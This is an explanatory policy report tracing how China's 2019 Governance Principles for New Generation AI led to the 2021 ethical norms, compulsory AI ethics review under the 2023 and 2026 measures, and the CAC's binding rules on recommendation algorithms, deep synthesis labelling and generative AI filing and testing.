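# China's 2019 Governance Principles for New Generation AI and How They Were Implemented

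## What the 2019 Principles say and who wrote them

The Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence are a short Chinese policy statement setting out eight aims for "responsible AI". A committee of seven experts published them on 17 June 2019, a few months after the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) set it up. The Principles are not legally binding, but Chinese agencies have since pursued similar aims in two ways. MOST and later the industry ministry turned ethical norms into a procedure for reviewing AI projects, and the internet regulator wrote binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

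### The 2017 plan and the agencies

The 2019 Principles grew out of an industrial strategy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation AI Development Plan meant to make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Most of the plan concerns research, industry and talent, but it also includes a timetable for rules (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas of AI by 2020. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of AI laws, norms and policies, and the capability to assess and control AI security. A more complete legal system was to follow by 2030. The State Council also wanted a system for tracing harm and assigning responsibility, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. It placed the office in charge of the plan inside the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST).

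Three agencies matter for what came later. MOST oversees research policy, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) described its role in AI governance as writing ethics principles and getting companies and institutes to create review boards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and online content, and Carnegie judged its moves the strongest and most immediately influential. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry. It wrote the three-year AI action plan (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018), and its research academy, CAICT, builds tools for testing and certifying "trustworthy AI". MIIT has since moved into ethics too, issuing trial measures on ethics review with nine other agencies in April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

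Chinese policy instruments differ in legal force. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations and then by rules that ministries and agencies issue, often jointly. All of these bind companies. Plans and policy opinions guide officials but do not by themselves create duties for private firms, and principles from an expert committee rank lower still. Most of China's binding AI rules are issued by ministries and agencies. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) describes the Chinese approach as rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems, without a single overarching AI law.

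The 2019 Principles are not law, but they have political backing, which carries some weight in China. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* as "enacted" by the central government, but the same entry describes the eight principles as "aspirational". The second description is more accurate. In October 2019, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science, told a Beijing conference that the text showed China's basic attitude to developing responsible AI, as reported in Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕*.

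### The expert committee

The plan office founded the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, according to the official introduction that accompanies the committee's Chinese original, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). The notes to New America's *Translation* (2019) of the principles date the founding to March 2019, while Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) dates it to February. The plan office held its yearly work conference on 15 February, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, so the earlier date may mark an announcement there and the later one the start of work, though this is a guess.

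Xue Lan, a public policy scholar and dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, chaired the expert committee. He also sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan. New America lists the other members:

- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com
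- Yin Qi, Megvii

Two of the seven committee members were executives at companies whose products the principles cover, the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. No member came from the CAC, which later wrote the binding rules. The committee collected suggestions online, debated drafts and consulted outside parties. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting.

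Other Chinese groups were writing similar documents in the same weeks. In late May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), whose lead drafter was the same Zeng Yi. On 31 May an industry alliance with more than 250 regular members, which MIIT's research academy had helped to found, published a draft pledge on self-discipline. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the full text of the pledge's seventeen or so commitments on safety, transparency and privacy. With so many similar texts, it is hard to tell which ones influenced later rules. A later rule's mention of traceability or platform monopolies could have come from any of them, or from a foreign text. According to Zhang Zhihao's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019), Zeng counted some 40 nations and international organisations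 with their own AI guidelines.

### Principles one to four

The committee addressed all eight principles to the "various parties related to AI development" and seldom said which party must do what. Readers can usually infer this from the task. For example, only a developer can remove bias from a training set, and breaking up a monopoly requires the state. But where the text doesn't name the responsible party, a company or ministry could treat the duty as someone else's.

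The first principle, harmony and friendliness, is the vaguest. Under it, AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and promote "human-machine harmony". The firmest part is a call to avoid misuse and prohibit abuse and malicious use. An outsider could at least look for laws that ban particular uses, but there is no test for harmony. The English versions also say AI development should respect "human rights", but the Chinese word is *quanyi* ("rights and interests"), which is looser than the usual term for human rights.

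The second principle, fairness and justice, calls on developers to eliminate bias and discrimination at every stage from data acquisition to application. An auditor with access to a system could check this by comparing its error rates across groups of people, but the committee named no groups and no measure of fairness. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared the text with the European Union's expert guidelines and concluded that the Chinese principles describe ideals to aim for, while the European ones set conditions to meet. As one example, they note that the Chinese principles call for eliminating bias only "as much as possible". Those words come from the official English version, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Chinese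 sentence has no such qualifier. Their general point still holds, since the Chinese text does call for "continuously" improving transparency, but it is stricter on bias than they suggest.

The third principle, inclusivity and sharing, mostly describes work for the state. It covers saving resources, narrowing regional gaps, providing AI education, helping disadvantaged groups and avoiding data and platform monopolies. Statistics exist on much of this, but there is no baseline or target, so almost any trend could count as progress. Regional inequality also changes for many reasons besides AI.

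The fourth principle, privacy, is easier to check. Under it, people should have a right to know and a right to choose, there should be boundaries on how anyone collects, stores, processes and uses personal information, and people should be able to withdraw consent. An outsider can read the law to see whether the boundaries exist, and a user can test whether an app lets them withdraw consent. Fung and Etienne argue that the clause targets only companies and malicious actors, because the Chinese state keeps full access to personal data. The text opposes "any" theft or illegal collection and exempts nobody, but it adds no limit where the law lets an agency collect data.

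### Principle five: secure and controllable

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (a system does not cause accidents) and security (nobody can attack it, and it does not threaten the state). New America's translators wrote "secure/safe and controllable" to keep both senses, while the official English version has only "safety".

The ambiguity matters because China could act mainly on one meaning of *anquan* and still say it had carried out the principle. Checking whether a car's vision system works in fog is an *anquan* assessment, and so is checking whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden text. The details under principle five mostly concern engineering, namely robustness and resistance to interference, but the 2017 plan's section on *anquan* supervision of AI opens with national security and state secrets.

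The Principles don't define "controllable" either. The industry alliance was more specific in its draft pledge, where the same phrase includes ensuring that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over.

The expert committee wrote that AI systems should first "continuously improve" in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability. They should then "gradually achieve" a state in which people can audit them, supervise them, trace what they did, and trust them. The first group of properties belongs largely to the system, while the second depends on giving outsiders access. The committee did not explain the order, but it makes sense. If a bank can see how its loan-scoring model works and give reasons for a refusal, an outside auditor has something to examine. If the bank also keeps records, an investigator can trace a wrongful refusal back to the data or the person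 behind it.

The Chinese phrase "gradually achieve" (*zhubu shixian*) commits developers to eventually building systems that people can audit, while the official English version commits them only to making systems "easier to audit and monitor". But the Chinese phrase sets no deadline, so a company complies as long as it makes its model slightly more transparent each year.

The last clause, to "form AI security assessment and management capabilities", is at least in large part a job for the state. It is one of the firmest commitments in the document because an outsider can check whether testing bodies, methods and mandatory assessments exist. The expert committee copied it character for character from the 2025 targets in the Chinese text of the State Council's 2017 plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, but left out the date.

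### Principles six and seven

The sixth principle, shared responsibility, mixes the two kinds of obligation. It says developers and users should obey the law, which was already required, and whoever applies AI should tell people about its possible risks and effects. Anyone can check for that notice by opening a product. The principle also calls for an accountability mechanism that divides responsibility among developers, users and recipients, which is a task for legislators and courts. Here too, the 2017 plan had already called for a traceability and accountability system.

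The seventh principle, open collaboration, calls for cooperation across disciplines and borders, and for an international governance framework with broad consensus, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". An observer can count dialogues and joint statements, but no country can achieve the consensus alone. The clause about respect also lets each government keep its own approach.

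### Principle eight: agile governance

Agile governance is the only one of the eight principles that is mainly about how to make rules. The Chinese text opens with an instruction to respect the "natural laws" of AI development. It then calls on those concerned to find and resolve risks promptly while AI develops, keep improving their technical tools and management, and apply the principles across a product's whole life cycle. The principle therefore combines speed in dealing with risks with reluctance to get in the technology's way. Li Renhan similarly said at the launch that regulation should steer AI and "leave room for exploration and growth".

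Xue Lan, one of the main architects of the idea, explained it at more length in a 2026 podcast interview, Kuo's *Agile Governance*. Xue said that regulators normally gather all the evidence, consult everyone and produce a comprehensive rule, but AI changes before they finish. They therefore have to move fast and accept that a rule will be neither complete nor accurate on everything. They should also stop treating companies as the enemy, and prefer light-touch tools. This theory is fuller than the 2019 text, and Xue gave it seven years later, when China's rules on algorithms and generative AI were already in force, so it is weak evidence of what the committee meant at the time.

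An outsider can partly check whether governance is agile by measuring the time between a new risk and a rule, and by counting how often an agency revises its rules. But a fast rule may be a bad one, and a regulator that does nothing can say it is respecting the laws of AI development. A 2024 Chinese paper, *人工智能敏捷治理实践* ("Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence"), notes that agility has become a consensus idea but that systematic analysis of how to achieve it is still lacking.

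The principle ends with a commitment to keep researching and anticipating the potential risks of "increasingly advanced AI", so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The Beijing Principles, published a few weeks earlier, had explicitly named artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The national text is more guarded, but its commitment still counts against Fung and Etienne's view that Chinese governance focuses on what AI is doing and not what it might become. In April 2026, Xue spoke at a Capitol Hill meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on existential risk from AI, as recorded in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Whether China funds and uses such research can be investigated, but the committee did not say how much would be enough.

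### What the text leaves out

The 2019 Principles have no enforcer, penalties or deadlines, although the plan they support has three deadlines. They do not define any of their main terms, including bias, controllability and "more advanced AI". The committee did not assign any body to report on progress. Probably the closest anyone came to an implementation plan was at the launch, when Zeng Yi said that "more concrete ways" of implementing the principles would appear in the new AI pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai.

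For each principle, it matters whether anyone carried out the commitment in a form that an outsider can see, and whether the 2019 text had anything to do with it. Sometimes the link is explicit. The opening lines of *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), with which MOST published the expert committee's 2021 Norms, list carrying out the 2019 Principles in detail as one of the Norms' purposes. Sometimes the link is in the wording. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, China's 2023 proposal for global AI governance, repeats phrases from principle one almost exactly. In other cases, there is a better explanation. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the CAC's first binding rules to the Communist Party's long-standing worries about online content, which are older than the expert committee.

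## From ethical norms to compulsory ethics review

The expert committee published the Norms on 25 September 2021, a little over two years after the Principles. They apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, and "management" includes making policy and supervising others, so they cover officials too. The full English text is in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The six basic requirements are human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical literacy. The 18 specific requirements are divided into five for management, four for research and development, four for supply and five for use. This division makes it clearer than in 2019 who is responsible for what. For example, the supplier is now the one who should tell users that a product contains AI.

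### What the 2021 Norms added

The biggest addition in the 2021 Norms gives some content to the undefined word "controllable". People have the right to accept or refuse an AI service, and at any time to leave an interaction or stop an AI system. (For "stop", AGORA's English copy has "suspend", while CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) has "terminate".) The Norms also make humans ultimately responsible, so a company should not answer a complaint by blaming its software.

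The expert committee gave these rights to "humans" in general without specifying who may exercise which right. A bank customer can reasonably refuse to talk to a chatbot, but nobody expects the customer to be able to switch off the bank's fraud detection. The requirements for suppliers are more practical. Suppliers should give users a simple way to choose or quit the AI mode and be ready to help others intervene when a system fails.

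Officials also received new duties. They should set clear limits on their own powers over AI and not use those powers to infringe people's legal rights. The 2019 Principles contain nothing so direct about the state. Agile governance also became a duty of officials, but with an emphasis on caution. They should respect how AI develops and not "rush for quick success".

The Norms have no enforcement mechanism or penalties, as CSET pointed out. If a company made its chatbot impossible to leave, a user could cite the Norms but could not use them to force a change. The expert committee remained responsible for interpreting the Norms and guiding their implementation, and it invited government departments, companies and universities to write more specific rules. Before ethics review became compulsory, the Norms already asked developers to strengthen it while collecting data and developing algorithms.

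### The 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures

Ethics review has long been practised in medicine, where a committee must approve a trial before any patient joins. In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on strengthening the governance of science and technology ethics. MIIT's science and technology department, in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes them as the top-level design for the whole field. The opinions also called for a national society for science ethics, which was founded at Fudan University on 27 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026).

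MOST and nine other bodies, including MIIT and the military's science and technology commission, turned the opinions into a procedure by issuing ethics review measures. The official notice is dated 7 September 2023, and the measures took effect that December. They cover all of science, but organisations in life sciences, medicine and AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches sensitive ethical areas. According to AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), a committee needs at least seven members, some of them from outside the organisation, and a decision needs the votes of two thirds of those present. Seven kinds of high-risk research also need a second review by outside experts. Four are biological or medical, such as altering the genes of human embryos, and three concern AI.

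The 2023 measures are based on the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and the 2022 opinions. Neither they nor the AI measures that followed in 2026 cite the 2019 Principles or the 2021 Norms. The Norms are therefore the last of these documents to build explicitly on the Principles.

### How a review works under the 2026 measures

MIIT and nine other agencies adopted separate measures for AI on 20 March 2026 and published them in early April. The measures apply to research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A company that only buys a finished AI product would probably not need a review.

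Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work on AI must set up an ethics committee. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", but MIIT dropped those words from the final version, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) points out. The duty is still not quite universal, because the article that creates it refers to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only where research is ethically sensitive. An organisation without a suitable committee can send its project to an outside "service centre", which local authorities or ministries may set up.

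The person in charge of a project applies before it starts. The application, as translated by Geopolitechs, has three main parts:

- a plan covering the project's purpose, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, and expected products and users
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring, preventing and responding to them
- a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity

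The committee then chooses one of three procedures. Under the general procedure, at least five members meet, and they must include people with different backgrounds in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If exactly five attend, four must vote in favour under the two-thirds rule from 2023. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve it, refuse it or send it back for changes, although it can extend this in complex cases. According to MIIT's Chinese explanation, the committee reviews a modified project again, so an applicant asked for changes doesn't yet have permission, although Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification". An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

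Two members can handle a simplified review if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if an approved project has only minor changes. If either member objects or has doubts, the case moves to the general procedure. Emergency reviews, for events such as epidemics, should normally take no more than 72 hours.

After approving a project, the committee must generally check on it at least every 12 months, or every six months if it is on the high-risk list. The committee can suspend or stop a project if its risks have changed.

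### An example: a model that can influence public opinion

The high-risk list has three items: systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. All three were already on the 2023 list, so MIIT did not widen the range of AI projects that need expert re-examination.

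Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to build a model that writes and ranks news commentary for a social media app. The model could influence public opinion, so it is on the list. The company would go through the following steps:

1. The project leader assesses the risks, for example that the model might spread false stories or favour one group's views, and applies to the company's ethics committee.
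2. At least five committee members meet and, within 30 days, give preliminary approval.
3. The company sends the application and the committee's opinion to the provincial authority. (A centrally owned state enterprise would go to a ministry instead.)
4. The authority forms a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the company's committee. They judge whether the first review followed the rules and weighed the risks reasonably. Approval takes two thirds of the whole panel, and the authority replies within 30 days.
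5. The company's committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion.
6. The company registers the project on a national platform within 30 days, reports on it every year, and reviews it at least every six months.

The two reviews together take up to about two months if nobody extends a deadline. The company's own committee formally makes the final decision, but in practice the expert panel has a veto, because the 2023 measures make it an offence to carry out a listed project that has not passed expert re-examination.

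But the company may be able to skip the expert re-examination under Article 26. The project must already be subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and that procedure must cover ethics. A filing with the CAC could therefore replace steps 3 and 4, but not the company's internal review. MIIT explained that the waiver is meant to reduce the compliance burden. The 2023 measures had a similar waiver, but it named only administrative approval, which is usually stricter than a filing.

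The waiver makes sense as a way to avoid duplicate checks. It could also exempt a large share of the projects in the public opinion category, since the CAC already watches these services most closely. It is unclear who decides whether a filing covers ethics well enough. The timing is also awkward, because ethics review comes before development starts, while a company normally files a service around the time it offers it to the public. According to Geopolitechs' commentary, companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article in its translation requires this.

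### The six criteria and the eight principles

Committees judge every project on six criteria, most of which have a clear counterpart in the 2019 Principles.

| 2026 criterion | What the committee asks | Closest 2019 principle |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the project have scientific or social value, and are its risks reasonable given the benefits? | Harmony and friendliness |
| Fairness and justice | Are the choice of data and the design reasonable, and do they prevent bias and "algorithmic exploitation"? | Fairness and justice; part of inclusivity and sharing |
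| Controllability and trustworthiness | Can the system cope with interference and extreme situations, and can users intervene? | Secure and controllable |
| Transparency and explainability | Does the developer disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks? | Secure and controllable |
| Traceable responsibility | Do logs record enough to trace each stage? | Shared responsibility; secure and controllable |
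| Privacy | Are there sufficient safeguards for private data? | Privacy |

The review criteria leave out open collaboration, agile governance and most of inclusivity and sharing. This is reasonable, since a committee can't sensibly assess whether a chatbot is agile or narrows the gap between regions. Elsewhere, the measures make these aims the government's job: it is to help small companies with reviews, promote international exchange and update the high-risk list.

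The surviving principles have also lost some of their content. The privacy criterion doesn't mention withdrawing consent, which the 2019 text does. Instead of the 2021 rights to refuse AI, leave it or shut it down, reviewers check only whether users can control and intervene in a system's basic operation. For a delivery platform's scheduling software, the "user" might be the platform rather than the courier who has to follow the schedule, although the ban on algorithmic exploitation may help the courier.

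The secure and controllable principle received the most coverage, with two criteria of its own and part of a third. All three use *anquan* mainly in its engineering sense. The high-risk list addresses political risk by covering influence on public opinion.

The 2026 measures probably also borrow wording from the 2021 Norms. The Chinese phrases for "protect privacy and security" and "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" appear side by side in the Norms, and identically in the measures' list of ethical principles. An earlier draft of the measures also listed "strengthening accountability", as translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. MIIT removed it from the final list of principles but kept traceable responsibility as a criterion.

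### Self-review and borrowed penalties

The most obvious weakness is that companies review themselves. The company pays for the committee, gives it staff and offices, and loses money if the committee refuses a project. The committee also decides whether a project belongs on the high-risk list, so a lenient committee can keep outside experts from seeing the project. A service centre is more distant from the company, but companies commission its work and it may not want to lose clients.

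As safeguards, committees must include people from outside the organisation and report every year, anyone can complain to the authorities, and a service centre may not carry out both reviews of the same project. Self-review is also practical because a company's engineers know its system far better than a provincial official does. Still, if a project is not on the list, the only outsiders who have to agree before work starts are those on the committee.

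Even an honest committee may struggle to apply the criteria, because words like "reasonable" and "sufficient" have no thresholds attached. Two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same error rates. Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in November 2026 that ethics has principles but lacks concrete yardsticks, which makes it hard to put into practice, according to Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026). The medical ethicist Liu Junrong also told Zhang Fan, in *AI与伦理* (2026), that the ability of ethics committees varies widely between institutions. Liu was talking about medicine, where such committees have existed for much longer, so new AI committees may well do worse.

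The 2026 measures set no penalties and instead refer to four laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If a company skips a review and also leaks personal data, the authorities can use the personal information law, but the measures don't indicate what penalty would apply if it only skips the review. The 2023 measures are a little clearer because they list offences, such as faking documents or starting without approval, but they also leave the punishment to other laws. They make each organisation mainly responsible for investigating its own violations.

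### The first months of practice

In May 2026 MIIT announced a pilot of the procedure, to run from 1 June to 30 November. It was to begin in provinces with national pilot zones for AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Each province was to nominate one or two cities. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) lists targets that include more than five standards, a database of risk cases and at least three expert re-examinations by provincial authorities. Three re-examinations are enough to test the forms and the timetable, but they would show little about whether experts are willing to stop a project that a company wants.

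On 26 August MIIT said it was organising ethics review in several cities. Beijing News's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) gives no figures for committees, reviews or refusals. The service centres were also slow to start. CAICT, MIIT's research academy, had signalled in spring that it would explore setting one up and was still preparing to do so in August, as MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported. The pilot ended on 30 November, and its results do not seem to be public yet.

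The national platform should eventually hold better evidence, because organisations must register their committees and listed projects there. But neither set of measures requires anyone to publish totals or decisions. Even a count of refusals could understate the committees' influence, since a company may quietly change or drop a project that its committee dislikes.

### From MOST to MIIT

MOST initially handled AI ethics and led the 2023 measures. Under the 2026 measures, it still coordinates the supervision of science ethics in general, but MIIT is responsible for AI ethics, interprets the measures and draws up the high-risk list with MOST. MIIT has also taken the lead internationally. In July 2026 it guided the release of an international action plan on AI ethics, with agile governance as one of its themes, according to Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026).

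The 2023 measures made this shift possible by allowing the ministry in charge of an industry to write more detailed rules for its field. None of the documents explains why MIIT did so. A likely reason is that most of the projects in question are now commercial products, and MIIT already deals with the companies and writes their technical standards. The 2026 measures fit this explanation, since they include a chapter on services and promotion for industry.

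It is less clear what happened to the 2019 expert committee. It may still exist on paper, but neither the 2023 nor the 2026 measures give it any formal role. The 2023 measures direct MOST to a different body, the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, for advice on important questions of ethics review. The industry and IT sector has its own expert committee on ethics, chaired by Wei Yiming. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) quotes him as wanting to turn abstract principles into measurable technical indicators.

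## How the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI work

While MOST worked on ethics, the CAC wrote three sets of binding rules. They cover recommendation algorithms (in force since 1 March 2022), deep synthesis (10 January 2023) and generative AI services (15 August 2023). Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or alter media. A public chatbot falls under all three sets of rules.

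### Recommendation algorithms

The recommendation rules cover more than their name suggests. According to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), they apply to algorithms that personalise feeds, rank posts, filter search results, generate content or dispatch workers. Providers must tell users that they use such an algorithm and publish its purpose and main workings. Users also have three rights:

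- **Switching off.** Providers must offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Because of the "or", a video app could comply with a feed that its algorithm still ranks by popularity.
- **Deleting tags.** Users can choose or delete the labels an app has attached to them, such as "new parent".
- **Getting an explanation.** If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it and bear liability. The rules don't define "major" or set how detailed the explanation must be.

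Sellers may not use a customer's habits or preferences to set "unreasonably" different prices. For example, an online shop could not charge a loyal customer more because she never compares prices, but it could probably offer new customers a discount. Platforms that schedule workers must protect their pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that assign orders and set working hours. The rules set no numerical standards here either, such as a minimum time per delivery.

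Many of the other duties concern content. Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of hot topics, and must have a way for staff to intervene manually. The CAC's draft had banned discriminatory or biased user tags, but the final version omits this ban.

A provider that denies users an off switch gets a warning first. If it refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. The rules set no fines of their own for unfair pricing or mistreatment of workers and refer to other laws instead.

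### Deep synthesis and labels

The deep synthesis rules, translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. Providers must verify users' identities, for example by phone or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish. Providers must also check what users type in and what the system produces.

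If a tool can edit faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. The provider only has to give the prompt, so it would probably still have complied with this article if a user clicked past the prompt and made a fake video of a colleague.

Providers must add a technical mark to everything their service generates or edits. They must also add a conspicuous label where the content could mislead the public, as with imitated voices and swapped faces. Nobody may remove or hide the mark or the label.

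In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies issued more detailed labelling measures, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cite the CAC's earlier rules as part of their legal basis. The technical details are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025. It has separate chapters on explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are embedded in the file for software to read. Using both helps because someone can crop a visible label out of a picture, and a screenshot may lose the embedded one.

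### How the generative AI rules changed

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The final version, issued in July, was much less strict. MERICS, a German research institute on China, counted the rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. The table compares DigiChina's text of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with AGORA's text of the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

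| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider can ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Before any launch to the public | Only for services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
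| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no deadline |
| Profiling users from their inputs | Banned | No explicit ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own; other laws apply |

The draft's demand for "true and accurate" output would have been close to impossible to meet, since no developer could guarantee that a chatbot would never make up facts. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a shift from results to conduct. A company whose chatbot gets a date wrong has not broken the final rule if it took effective measures to reduce errors. The company must still use lawful sources for its training data, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information.

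Some of the deletions matter less than they seem. For example, the final text dropped the draft's requirement that users give their real identities, but the deep synthesis rules, which also cover question-and-answer systems, still require identity checks.

The final text also exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and public cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A hospital could therefore test a diagnostic model internally without following these rules. The draft's Chinese wording was ambiguous about such cases, and DigiChina translated it as covering research and development in general. The exemption doesn't cover ethics review.

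### The algorithm registry

The recommendation rules created the algorithm registry, and the CAC reused it for deep synthesis and generative AI. Providers must file if their service has "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capability", meaning it can sway opinion or move people to act together. None of the three rules defines this test, and it is broad in practice. The first filings made public, in August 2022, included some for apps that recommend parenting tips, according to Sheehan (2023) in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. Companies that supply deep synthesis technology to other providers must file too. Each filing covers an algorithm, not a product, so some companies made more than five for one app, Sheehan found.

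Under the recommendation rules, a provider must file within ten working days of starting the service. It gives its name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The CAC then has 30 working days to register the algorithm and issue a number, which the provider must display. As written, the rules allow the CAC to refuse only if documents are missing.

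The CAC asks companies for more information than the rules specify. Sheehan found that the CAC's user manual for the registry includes questions about whether the input data contains biometric or identity information, and a request to list every open-source and self-built training dataset. The manual doesn't explain what the security self-assessment should contain. Sheehan thinks companies probably follow a 2018 CAC document on assessing internet services that can influence opinion.

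The public sees only a small part of each filing, mainly a short, non-technical description of the algorithm. The food delivery company Meituan, for example, said that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Couriers can't check this claim because the CAC keeps the rest of the filing private to protect trade secrets.

For generative AI, the registry has become more like a licensing system, although the rules don't mention a licence. Regulators began to withhold registration until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. According to Sun and Zeng, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the generative AI rules took effect.

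### An example: a chatbot from training data to launch

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to offer the public a text chatbot in Chinese and English. A general chatbot can almost certainly influence opinion, so the company needs a security assessment and a filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out the tests. The standard is only recommended, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to register.

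The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are seriously inaccurate answers and useless ones, mainly in sensitive fields such as medicine.

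The company would go through these steps:

1. **Choose the data.** It samples each website or dataset before collecting anything, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection.
2. **Filter the data.** It filters everything with keywords, classification models or human checks. To test the result, reviewers examine at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must be clean, so up to 160 bad items are allowed. A software check of at least a tenth of the data must find 98% clean.
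3. **Label the data.** People who label examples for training may not review their own work, and a reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer.
4. **Test the answers.** The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and must update them monthly. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of every risk.
5. **Test the refusals.** It prepares at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, testers draw 300 from each set. The chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the first 300 and no more than 15 of the others.
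6. **Prepare the service.** The company publishes the chatbot's limitations, appoints staff to monitor it, and lets users stop their inputs from being used for training, in no more than four clicks if this is a menu option.
7. **File and launch.** It submits the assessment and the algorithm filing. It would be wise to wait for registration before launching, given how regulators use the registry.

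The 90% pass rate applies to the model's raw answers, before the company adds filters. Those filters can draw on a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company updates every week.

The questions the chatbot should answer cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. The answers may still not be candid, because they have to avoid the risks under "socialist core values".

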